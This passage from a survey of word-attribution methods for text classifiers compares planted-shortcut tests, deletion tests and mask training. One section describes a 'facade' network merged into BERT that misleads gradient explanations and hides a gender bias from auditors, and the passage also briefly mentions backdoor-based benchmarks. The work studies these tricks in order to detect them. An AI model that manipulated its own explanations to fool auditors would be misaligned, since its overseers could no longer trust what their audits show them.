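They trained BERT and an LSTM on each of the nine combinations of rule and dataset, then checked that the models used the rules. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, every model reached at least 99.7 per cent accuracy. Models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent on the same texts, so nothing in the texts except the shortcut predicted the labels. Averaged over the three rules, accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

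High accuracy doesn't prove that the shortcut mattered in every text, because some texts already supported the planted label. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test on texts where the rule reversed the original label, and got very similar results.

### How often each method found the planted tokens

Their main measure, precision, is the share of planted tokens that a method places at the top of its ranking. The top means the first token for the single-token rule and the first two for the other rules, so a method that finds only one token of a pair scores 0.5. On the LSTM, random scores reached a precision of at most 0.10. In the table, "one", "context" and "order" stand for the three rules, and the last column averages the nine results.

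| Model and method | SST-2 one | SST-2 context | SST-2 order | IMDB one | IMDB context | IMDB order | Toxicity one | Toxicity context | Toxicity order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient saliency (L2) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| LSTM, gradient-times-input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
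| LSTM, integrated gradients (zero) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| BERT, gradient saliency (L2) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| BERT, gradient-times-input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| BERT, integrated gradients (mask) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
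| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Gradient-times-input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision on the same rule in BERT was 0.29 to 0.59. Gradient saliency did better on BERT, where it scored between 0.87 and 1.00. On the LSTM it scored about 0.5 on the two-token rules, the score a method gets by finding one token of each pair. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections may make its gradients less noisy.

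Methods that succeeded on an easy shortcut did not always succeed on a harder one. On IMDB, the score for gradient-times-input in the LSTM fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the rule changed from a single token to a token in context, so testing only single tokens would have made the method look perfect for this model.

### Reducing a gradient to one number

The gradient for a token is a vector with hundreds of numbers, and a heat-map needs one score per token. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the numbers. The L2 norm is the vector's length, the square root of the sum of squares. Other options are the plain average of the numbers and the dot product with the token's embedding, which is gradient-times-input. Take two tokens with two-number vectors, A with gradient (4, −3) and embedding (1, 2), and B with gradient (1, 1) and embedding (1, 1):

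| Reduction | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 7 | 2 |
| L2 norm | 5 | 1.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dot product with the embedding | −2 | 2 |

The output is much more sensitive to A, and both norms rank A first. But the average and the dot product rank B first, because A's positive and negative numbers partly cancel.

Bastings and colleagues found that on BERT both norms worked equally well, while averaging the gradient's components gave a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46. They use this to explain why gradient methods in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. That study used the average, partly because norms have no sign and cannot show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction.

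Layer normalisation offers a fuller explanation for BERT. It subtracts the mean of a token's vector, so adding the same amount to every number in the vector leaves the output unchanged. The sum of the gradient's components is the slope in that direction, so it must be zero. Because BERT normalises each token's vector straight away, the average component should be zero for every token, and any computed average should be mostly rounding error.

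The results for logit and probability gradients support this. For a given text, the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the logit multiplied by the same positive number for every token, so both should rank the tokens identically. The two norms gave the same precision with either gradient, but the average scored 0.41 for logits and 0.43 for probabilities on single tokens in SST-2.

Gradient-times-input has a similar cancellation problem on BERT, because rescaling a token's vector also leaves the output almost unchanged. On SST-2 it ranked the single planted token first in 29 per cent of texts, but the token's average rank across all texts was 17. Its average rank in the remaining texts must therefore have been about 24. Those texts had only 20 tokens or slightly more, so the token was usually at or near the bottom, which suggests that the method often gave it a large score with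 the wrong sign. Ranking by absolute value might have found the token more often, but Bastings and colleagues did not include that variant.

### Changing the baseline for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients from a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient-times-input on all nine BERT tests, as expected from how layer normalisation responds to rescaling. Using BERT's mask-token embedding as the baseline instead raised precision on single tokens from 0.29 to 0.71 on SST-2, from 0.59 to 0.99 on IMDB, and from 0.41 to 0.69 on Toxicity. The path from the mask embedding to the word embedding changes the vector's direction as well as its length, so the output can change gradually along it.

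A baseline using the padding token, which fills up short texts, did well on single tokens in SST-2 (0.79) but badly on IMDB (0.28). Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the mask baseline's precision on Toxicity from 0.69 to 0.27. The factor that converts a logit gradient into a probability gradient varies along the path, so it changes how much each point counts in the average. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference in most cases. Even the best version was far less precise than gradient saliency on BERT.

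### LIME and erasure

LIME was the only erasure-based method in the comparison. It makes many copies of a text, hides a random set of tokens in each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which tokens were visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each token's score is its coefficient in this model. Unlike occlusion, LIME estimates a token's average effect across many partly hidden texts.

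LIME was the most consistent method, with an average precision of 0.85 on the LSTM and 0.83 on BERT. Gradient-times-input nearly matched it on the LSTM, at 0.82, but reached only 0.44 on BERT. LIME had no built-in advantage here, because the test removes nothing from the text.

These LIME results required 3,000 altered copies of each text. On BERT, LIME's precision on single tokens in Toxicity rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 1.00 with 3,000, and most of the gain came by 1,000. LIME also had trouble finding both tokens of some pairs in long texts. For the token-in-context rule on IMDB with BERT, a reader would have had to go down LIME's ranking 97 places on average to find both tokens, compared with two places for gradient saliency.

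LIME's average precision also depends on how it hides tokens. On BERT, it was 0.83 when LIME replaced them with the "unknown word" token, 0.78 with the mask token, and 0.76 when LIME deleted them. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned to handle the unknown-word token because its training sometimes replaced ordinary words with that token, but it had not seen the mask token since BERT's original training.

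*LIME-LLM* (2026) makes a related criticism of LIME, that its deletions produce broken text, and uses a language model to write fluent replacements. On SST-2, this raised the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores separate important words from others, from 0.510 for standard LIME to 0.681. Integrated gradients scored 0.665, so standard LIME does not always outperform it.

### Randomising the weights

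Another constructed test replaces a model's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. If an attribution barely changes, it cannot be explaining what the model learned. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the best-known results, from a 2018 paper on image models. Gradient saliency changed greatly, but the gradient-times-input attribution for a picture of a bird showed the bird's outline throughout, because multiplying by the pixels copied the picture into the attribution.

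Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the test with integrated gradients on an image network and on a BERT classifier trained on SST-2. They computed the scores with and without the final multiplication by input minus baseline. On images, the scores without the multiplication changed much more when they randomised the weights. On text, both versions soon had a median cosine similarity near zero with the original scores, where 1 would mean the same pattern.

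They attribute the difference to text methods adding up the scores for all the numbers in an embedding, which lets positive and negative scores cancel. Embeddings also have no visible outline to preserve. The test on text was small, with plots for one sentence and averages over ten.

A faithful method must pass this test, but passing is weak evidence that a method works, because random scores would also change with every new set of weights. Integrated gradients passed on BERT, but with a zero baseline it ranked a single planted token first in only 29 per cent of SST-2 texts. The cancellation that makes scores respond to new weights can also hide the token the trained model relies on.

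Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, give a more general reason to prefer planted evidence. Deletion tests change the inputs and randomisation tests change the model, so a bad result may come from the change rather than the attribution method. Their benchmark for image models plants a trigger during training. A drawback of planted-evidence tests is that researchers examine a model made for the experiment, which may behave differently from the ordinary model they want to understand.

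### Gradients that mislead on purpose

A model's developer can also change its gradients while keeping its predictions almost the same. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to the output f(x) = x changes the output by at most 0.01, but the slope, which was 1 everywhere, now varies between −9 and 11. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) changed the gradients of text classifiers in this way in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. They trained a small "facade" network to give nearly uniform predictions while having large gradients at chosen words, either the first word of the text or stop words such as "the" and "of". They then added its output to that of a BERT classifier.

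To hide the facade, Wang and colleagues merged the two networks layer by layer into a model that was the size of the larger standard version of BERT and ran on the same code. The merged sentiment classifiers predicted the same label as the original in 99 per cent of cases. Each word was scored by the absolute value of gradient-times-input. The first-word facade raised the share of texts in which the first word scored highest from 8.3 to 99.5 per cent. The stop-word facade raised the share in which a stop word scored highest from 13.9 to 97.2 per cent.

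The attack was less effective on a question-answering model, where the first word got the top score 49 per cent of the time. The stop-word version also lowered that model's exact-match accuracy from 77.0 to 73.4 per cent.

Integrated gradients hardly changed on the sentiment task, ranking the first word highest in 2.2 per cent of texts before the merger and 2.8 per cent after it. Its scores add up to a difference in output (a property called completeness), and the facade changes that difference very little. But the share of texts with the first word ranked highest rose to 47.8 per cent when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients.

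The researchers also hid a gender bias this way. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data with few female surgeons and few male physicians. In the original model, gender pronouns scored 15 per cent above the average token. After the merger they scored 56 per cent below average, although accuracy barely changed. An auditor relying on gradient-times-input would probably have missed the bias, but integrated gradients still gave the pronouns above-average scores.

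The manipulated gradients are correct derivatives, because the merged model's output is steep around the first word. They mislead only someone who assumes a steep slope means the word mattered for the prediction. Wang and colleagues expect methods that look only at outputs, such as LIME, to be unaffected. They did not test this, and they note that other researchers had fooled LIME by different means. They recommend using several methods that work differently.

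### Milder shortcuts and newer models

Bastings and colleagues trained one model per setting and report a single run, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary with another random start. All their tasks are in English and have two labels. Their rules are more obvious than natural ones, since the tokens are new to the dataset and always predict the label. A natural cue is usually an ordinary word that predicts the label only some of the time, and the model may not use it. *UNMASK* (2026) therefore separates finding a suspicious correlation in the data from verifying that the classifier uses it.

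Some natural shortcuts do not depend on any particular word. In the case studies of *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, scores for input words revealed reliance on the numeric ratings in IMDB reviews, but not a model's tendency to predict that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested a milder planted rule on GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They put one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones. When only 0.3 per cent of the training reviews contained a planted name, swapping in the name associated with the opposite label lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When the names matched their label only 80 per cent of the time, the swap still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

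Eshuijs and colleagues then compared the absolute values of the scores for a shortcut name and a random name in the same place. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did. Their own new method traces the output of influential attention heads back to the tokens those heads attend to. It did about as well as LIME by one measure and better by another, and it needed one forward pass instead of 3,000. They had designed it after studying this same shortcut, so the comparison favours it. They did not test gradient saliency or gradient-times-input.

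Other recent tests also leave the comparison open. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) combines attention and gradients into one score that makes planted rare words stand out in BERT, which fits the earlier success of gradient saliency on that model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, changed the sentiment of sentences in known ways and scored the smallest GPT-2 model's internal features instead of words. Attribution recovered inserted sentiment with an area under the ROC curve of 0.792, but the figure for deleted sentiment was only 0.520, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

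No planted-evidence study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full comparison on a large language model, so nobody knows whether gradient saliency would still come first. The ranking may not carry over. Many newer models let a token's vector bypass the first normalisation, so the cancellation that hurts gradient-times-input on BERT may be less severe. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces a model's answers to passages in long prompts, reports that summed L1 norms of gradients can be very noisy and perform poorly. The prompt-debugging tool in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024) offers both the L2 norm and gradient-times-input for models such as Gemma and Llama 2, so users already have to choose between them.

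## Deletion tests on trained text classifiers

Ordinary classifiers have no planted token for an attribution method to find, so researchers usually use deletion tests instead. Three comparisons from 2019 to 2022 used these tests. LIME did best in one, gradients did best in another, and the best method in the third depended on the settings. Much of the disagreement seems to come from whether the scores are signed and how classifiers respond to text with parts missing.

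### LIME and gradients in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues scored words with simple gradients, attention weights and LIME on all seven ERASER datasets. Their classifier passed BERT's output to an LSTM to handle texts longer than BERT's 512-token limit. On Evidence Inference and BoolQ, whose texts average thousands of tokens, they replaced BERT with fixed word vectors. The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better), averaged over the cuts.

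| Dataset | Comp., gradient | Comp., LIME | Comp., random | Suff., gradient | Suff., LIME | Suff., random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 | −0.138 | −0.128 | −0.026 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.031 | −0.154 | 0.005 |
| Movies (film reviews) | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
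| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. Gradient scores had higher comprehensiveness than both attention and random scores on all seven, though often by a small margin. They did worse on sufficiency. On BoolQ, FEVER and CoS-E, keeping only the words with the highest gradient scores preserved the prediction slightly less well than keeping random words.

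LIME had some advantage in this test, because it also scores words by hiding them and recording the output. Text length also affects the results. An e-SNLI pair averages 16 tokens, so the top 5 per cent is less than one token and the top 20 per cent is about three. Few sentence pairs still make sense with only three words left, and keeping even LIME's choice of words lowered the probability by 0.389 on average. The classifiers for Evidence Inference and BoolQ were also weak, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances the classes) of 0.43 and 0.47, so their results provide little evidence about attribution.

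### Scores with and without a sign

ERASER left out gradient-times-input and occlusion. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) included both in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* and reached the opposite conclusion, that gradient methods are the most faithful. They used e-SNLI, ERASER's film reviews and tweets labelled by sentiment. On each dataset they trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words, five times each.

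Their test masks tokens in order of score, in steps of 10 per cent, until all are masked. It records the classifier's F1 score at each step and takes the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area means that F1 fell sooner, which counts in favour of the attribution.

| Method | BERT e-SNLI | BERT films | BERT tweets | CNN e-SNLI | CNN films | CNN tweets | LSTM e-SNLI | LSTM films | LSTM tweets |
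|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency (L2) | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 | 34.2 | 49.0 | 35.7 | 38.3 | 36.2 | 37.2 |
| Gradient-times-input, length | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 | 31.6 | 49.2 | 35.9 | 38.0 | 36.0 | 36.8 |
| Gradient-times-input, average | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 | 47.1 | 62.1 | 64.5 | 49.5 | 43.6 | 48.7 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 | 54.3 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 54.7 | 45.0 | 48.7 |
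| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 44.4 | 55.0 |

Both versions of gradient-times-input multiply each component of the embedding by the matching component of the gradient. The "average" version takes the mean of these products. It ranks words exactly as the usual dot product does, because the mean is the dot product divided by a constant. The "length" version takes the square root of the sum of the products' squares, which discards their signs. In the earlier example of two tokens, A's products are 4 and −6, so its dot product is −2 but its length is 7.2. B has a dot product of 2 and a length of 1.4, so the two versions rank the tokens in opposite orders.

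In this study, therefore, only the length version of gradient-times-input did well. With BERT on e-SNLI and tweets, the ordinary signed version scored 57.0 and 55.5, about the same as masking words in random order (56.1 and 56.5). Signed gradient-times-input also did badly on BERT in the planted-evidence tests.

The same division held across the nine variants of six methods that Atanasova and colleagues tested. In all nine combinations of network and dataset, every unsigned score beat every signed one. The unsigned scores include two versions of gradient saliency, and the signed scores include occlusion and LIME. They suggest that averaging over embedding components smooths out the differences between words, but occlusion and LIME don't do this averaging. The study doesn't show that gradients beat erasure as such, because nearly all its gradient successes were unsigned and all its erasure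 methods were signed.

Occlusion also did surprisingly badly, given that the test masks words. Part of the reason may be that occlusion and the test erased words differently. Occlusion replaced each token with a baseline of zero, whereas the test used a mask token. Occlusion also changed one word at a time, while the first step of the test masked dozens of tokens in a long review. Whatever the cause, a method that scores words by erasing them can evidently still do badly on a test that erases them somewhat differently.

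The erasure methods were better at indicating the classifier's confidence. Atanasova and colleagues predicted the confidence from the attribution scores alone, and the predictions were most accurate with occlusion, LIME and a method that samples random combinations of words. They expected this, since these methods calculate their scores from differences in confidence. But occlusion took about 120 times as much computation as gradient saliency on film reviews with BERT.

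The film-review results with BERT are weak evidence for any method. Random order scored 49.3 and the best attribution method scored 49.1, while the gradient methods' scores had standard deviations of about 9 across training runs. The test set had only 199 reviews. Atanasova and colleagues report one random score per dataset rather than one per network, so comparisons with random order are rough.

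### Changing the winner by changing the settings

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, varied how they combined components and which output they explained. They trained two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English sentence pairs with three random starts each. The task was natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They explained either the score of the predicted class or the loss, which measures error against the correct label.

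The first four columns below give the deletion measures from ERASER. The last two give a separate test that compares translations.

| Method | Comp., prediction | Comp., loss | Suff., prediction | Suff., loss | Translation test, prediction | Translation test, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency (L2) | 0.316 | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.264 | 0.566 | 0.567 |
| Gradient-times-input, average | 0.295 | 0.307 | 0.281 | 0.278 | 0.059 | 0.076 |
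| Gradient-times-input, length | 0.315 | 0.298 | 0.248 | 0.268 | 0.720 | 0.721 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 0.304 | 0.293 | 0.286 | 0.231 | 0.188 | 0.244 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.310 | 0.316 | 0.267 | 0.280 | 0.610 | 0.564 |
| Occlusion | 0.290 | 0.308 | 0.289 | 0.266 | 0.148 | 0.205 |

A different method or version scored best in each of the four deletion columns. On comprehensiveness, gradient saliency scored best for the predicted class and the length version of integrated gradients scored best for the loss. On sufficiency, the length version of gradient-times-input scored best for the predicted class and the average version of integrated gradients scored best for the loss.

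These rankings of the methods seem fragile. When the classifier is right and gives its class probability p, the loss is −log p, so its gradient is the gradient of p multiplied by −1/p, a factor that is the same for every word. Gradient saliency ignores the sign, so it ranks the words identically whether it explains the probability or the loss. Its comprehensiveness can differ between the two only because of texts that the classifier got wrong. Those texts changed it from 0.316 to 0.301, more than the gap between several of the methods.

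All 13 variants in the study had a comprehensiveness between 0.278 and 0.316. Zaman and Belinkov did not report a random baseline, so it's unclear how much of that an arbitrary word ordering would have achieved. They conclude that deletion measures cannot properly distinguish the methods, which they blame on the unnatural texts that deletion creates.

Their alternative compares explanations of the same sentence in different languages, without deleting any words. They explain a sentence pair in English and in translation, match the words with an alignment program, and add up the scores of the foreign words that correspond to each English word. They calculate the rank correlation between the English scores and these sums. The correlations, averaged over Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, ranged from nearly 0 to 0.72.

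This spread is much wider, but a method can be consistent between languages without being faithful. The second-best method, at 0.697, scored each word by the size of the model's internal activations. It does not use the prediction, so its results were identical for the predicted class and the loss. A method that scored words by their rarity might do well for similar reasons. Madsen and colleagues add that the test depends on the model treating all languages alike. If the model used different cues in English and German, a faithful method would have to give different explanations.

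### Confusion caused by missing words

Zaman and Belinkov's objection applies to deletion tests generally. For a classifier trained on complete texts, a review with a third of its words missing is out-of-distribution. The probability of the predicted label may fall for that reason, or because the missing words mattered. For example, if a classifier tended to label any heavily masked text as negative, positive reviews would show large drops whichever words the researchers masked, and negative reviews would show small ones.

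Comparing each method with random deletion removes the effect of having gaps at all, but some gaps may make a text more unnatural than others. Masking all the verbs could disrupt a classifier more than masking commas, even if the classifier used neither to decide the label. Zaman and Belinkov argue that this kind of noise unfairly favours occlusion and similar methods, because these already compute their scores from unnatural texts. They found that such methods did relatively better on the deletion measures than on the translation test.

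Classifiers can also be too confident on damaged text. Atanasova and colleagues report that *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng et al., 2018) found that models stayed confident after losing most of their input words, even when the remaining few looked like nonsense to people. A good sufficiency score may therefore reflect misplaced confidence in a fragment.

Madsen and colleagues found direct evidence of the problem in classifiers built on RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. They masked every token in a text, which left the classifier no information except the text's length. A good classifier should still do at least as well as one that always guesses the most common class, but those trained in the usual way did worse. RoBERTa's original training included mask tokens, but only for a small share of the words in a text, and training it to classify had probably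 undone much of what it learned about them.

### Retraining after each deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a remedy in 2019, in a method called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher computes attributions for the whole dataset, masks the top-scored parts of every example, trains a new model on the masked data and measures its performance. Because the new model is trained on texts with gaps, gaps are no longer unfamiliar input. If it performs as well as the original model, the masked parts were apparently not needed for the task.

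A classifier retrained for ROAR may keep its accuracy because other words carried the same information as the masked ones. Suppose the original classifier relied on "superb" and ignored "wonderful". After the researcher masks "superb" everywhere, the new classifier can learn to use "wonderful" and reach the same accuracy. An attribution that ranked "superb" highly was right about the original classifier, but it scores poorly under ROAR because accuracy did not fall.

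In 2022, Madsen, Meade and others addressed this with a recursive version of the test. It masks a tenth of the tokens, retrains the classifier, computes new attributions on it, and masks another tenth. If the new attributions give "wonderful" a high score, it can be masked in the next round, so redundant evidence is removed sooner.

Madsen and colleagues list the remaining drawbacks. Repeated training takes a lot of computation, and the results apply only to newly trained classifiers, so they don't show whether an attribution is faithful to a deployed one. Retraining can also introduce new redundancies, which make faithfulness look lower than it is. The procedure also leaks the correct label, because the attributions explain that label and it therefore influences which words are masked. A retrained classifier could learn to infer the label from the pattern of masked words.

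### Training a classifier to expect masks

The alternative from Madsen and colleagues is to get the classifier used to masks before anyone tests an attribution. Hase and colleagues had done something similar in 2021 for a fixed number of masked words. Madsen and colleagues extend the idea to any number, which a full deletion curve requires:

1. During training, leave half of the texts in each batch intact. For every other text, draw a masking rate at random between 0 and 100 per cent and mask roughly that share of its tokens at random.
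2. Choose the best version of the classifier using two copies of the validation data, one intact and one randomly masked.
3. Check whether texts masked according to an attribution still look familiar to the classifier.
4. Compute attributions for the correct label and mask the top 10 per cent of the tokens. Recompute the attributions on the masked text, mask another 10 per cent, and continue until nothing is left.
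5. Repeat the deletion in random order. The method's score is the area between the two performance curves, and it is positive if masking by attribution does more damage than masking at random.

Step 3 matters because the classifier was trained on random gaps, but the attribution determines the gaps in a deletion test. The check compares each internal feature's largest value in a text with the values from validation texts, then combines these comparisons into a single p-value. Only the mask-trained classifiers passed consistently, although fully masked texts still looked unusual on a few datasets. Passing does not prove that a text resembles the training data, because the check may miss some differences.

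Mask training did not lower performance on intact text in any of the 16 datasets, but it took roughly twice as many passes through the data. On two synthetic question-answering tasks, some training runs of the larger model failed to converge. Researchers also can't use the method to evaluate attributions for an existing classifier that learned only from complete texts, so developers must plan for the test before training. But unlike ROAR, the method lets researchers test the same classifier that people use.

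### Rankings on mask-trained classifiers

The table gives the area between the curves, in percentage points, for SST-2 and for bAbI-2, a set of synthetic stories with questions. Leave-one-out is occlusion with the mask token. Beam search looks directly for the most damaging deletion order.

| Method | SST-2, signed | SST-2, unsigned | bAbI-2, signed | bAbI-2, unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency (L2) | – | 12.2 | – | 28.5 |
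| Gradient-times-input | −3.7 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 | 40.2 | 28.5 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | – | 41.1 | – |

Beam search performed best on both datasets. On SST-2, leave-one-out was a close second, well ahead of integrated gradients, but on bAbI-2 those two methods were practically tied. The signed and unsigned forms of gradient-times-input came last, and on SST-2 the signed form did worse than deleting words at random.

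Madsen and colleagues call the failure of gradient-times-input surprising, because gradient saliency and integrated gradients both did much better. The failure is probably due to layer normalisation, which both RoBERTa and BERT apply to each token's combined vector straight away.

Integrated gradients succeeded here, although on BERT with a zero baseline it did exactly as badly as gradient-times-input in the planted-evidence tests. A difference in where the baseline was applied may explain this. Madsen and colleagues also used a zero baseline, but they applied it to the choice of word, before the model adds the position vector. Under their definition, the word vector shrinks to zero while the position vector stays the same, so the combined vector changes direction along the path and normalisation doesn't cancel that change. This explanation is inferred from their definitions, and they did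 not test it.

Signed scores helped integrated gradients and leave-one-out in the study by Madsen and colleagues, whereas every signed method did badly in the study by Atanasova and colleagues. The result from Madsen and colleagues is easier to understand, because signed scores let the test mask the words that support the correct label first and leave the words that oppose it. The classifier then tends towards the opposite label, and its accuracy can fall below chance.

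The size of the effect on SST-2 suggests that this happened often. If accuracy on fully masked sentences was about 51 per cent, the share of the more common label, then accuracy under random masking averaged about 81 per cent. Under masking by signed leave-one-out, the average was 51.6 points lower, at about 30 per cent. The classifier apparently predicted the wrong label for most sentences in the middle of the test. This result reflects which words the classifier responds to, but it goes beyond showing that the prediction lost its support.

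### How far occlusion benefits from its own test

Leave-one-out's built-in advantage on a masking test extends beyond the first word here, because Madsen and colleagues recompute the scores after masking each 10 per cent of the tokens. In a ten-token sentence, leave-one-out therefore always masks the word whose removal at that step most reduces the probability of the correct label. This makes it a step-by-step search for a good test result rather than an independent theory about which words matter.

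The unsigned scores show roughly how large this advantage is. Taking absolute values mixes supporting and opposing words, so leave-one-out no longer chooses the most damaging masks. Its lead over gradient saliency is then only 4.4 points on SST-2, and the two are equal on bAbI-2. Among the signed scores, leave-one-out is 19.8 points ahead of integrated gradients on SST-2 but 0.1 points behind on bAbI-2. The circularity objection is therefore reasonable for SST-2, though integrated gradients may also have real weaknesses there. On bAbI-2, integrated gradients did about as well as leave-one-out without masking any words, so its score cannot be due to sharing an operation with the test.

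In the planted-evidence tests on BERT, gradient saliency beat LIME. This is also evidence against ranking erasure methods first in general, although the tests did not include leave-one-out.

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2023) proposed using beam search to optimise the deletion score directly. This is the extreme case of the circularity, because the method optimises the same score that is used to evaluate it. The search starts with the full text, tries masking each word, and keeps a fixed number of the most damaging choices. It then tries adding each remaining word to each of these choices, again keeps the best, and repeats until every word is masked.

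Leave-one-out can miss the effect of words that substitute for each other. Suppose a classifier's logit starts at −1, gains 3 if a review contains "superb" or "wonderful" or both, and gains 1 if it contains "fun". With all three words, the logit is 3 and the probability of a positive label is 0.95. Masking "fun" lowers the probability to 0.88, but masking only "superb" or only "wonderful" leaves it unchanged.

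Leave-one-out therefore masks "fun" first. The probability after each masking is 0.88, 0.88 and 0.27, for an average drop of 0.28. Masking "superb", "wonderful" and "fun" in that order gives 0.95, 0.50 and 0.27, for an average drop of 0.38. Recomputing the scores does not help leave-one-out, because "fun" still goes first. Beam search finds the better order because it keeps "superb" as a candidate even though masking it seems useless at first.

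In this example the search describes the classifier more accurately, since "superb" and "wonderful" together matter more than "fun". But a search can also find a combination of deletions that the classifier reacts to oddly, and the high score alone wouldn't reveal the difference. The search therefore depends on masked text resembling the classifier's training data. Madsen and colleagues, whose training method was meant to address this problem, say that Zhou and Shah set it aside as a separate issue.

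The number of forward passes the search needs grows with the square of the text's length. Madsen and colleagues kept 10 choices at each step, so a 20-token sentence needs up to 4,000 forward passes and a 500-token review up to 2.5 million. They could not run the search on the datasets with the longest texts. The search is also approximate, and leave-one-out occasionally beat it.

### Putting deletion scores on a common scale

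The score of an optimised deletion order can still serve as an estimate of the best score available. On SST-2, signed leave-one-out reached 91 per cent of the beam-search score and signed integrated gradients 56 per cent. On bAbI-2, both reached 98 per cent. Unlike the raw areas, these percentages show how much a better ranking could have improved the score.

Madsen and colleagues report a normalised score with a different ceiling. They divide the area between the random curve and the attribution's curve by the area between the random curve and the classifier's performance on fully masked text. A method would get 100 per cent if its first step reduced the classifier to its performance on fully masked text. The scale works for unsigned scores, but signed scores can exceed 100 per cent because masking in their order can make the classifier predict the wrong label. Signed leave-one-out reached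 171 per cent on SST-2.

On this scale, unsigned scores can be compared roughly with those from recursive ROAR:

| Unsigned method | SST-2, mask training | SST-2, recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, mask training | bAbI-2, recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency (L2) | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Gradient-times-input | 23.5 | 18.6 | 92.0 | 48.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |

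The order is the same on SST-2, but on bAbI-2 integrated gradients falls from first to last under recursive ROAR. Madsen and colleagues suspect that their higher scores come partly from avoiding the label leak and partly from mask training, which may make gradients more informative. The two tests use different classifiers, so the table does not show how much each cause contributes. They also could not measure the effect of mask training alone, because they consider the test invalid on a classifier trained without it.

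Two methods from 2026 address the same weaknesses in other settings. The pertinence score for graphs includes a comparison with random deletion, and *LIME-LLM* uses fluent replacements instead of leaving gaps. Such replacements measure something slightly different from deletion, because the output then depends on the new words as well as on the missing ones.

All the classifiers in these deletion tests are small by current standards, and the newest date from 2019. Mask training also relies on a model that already has a mask token, which most generative language models lack. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding one in further training, or telling an instruction-following model in the prompt that some of the text has been redacted, but they tested neither approach for this purpose.

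## Generative language models: scoring the prompt for a generated answer

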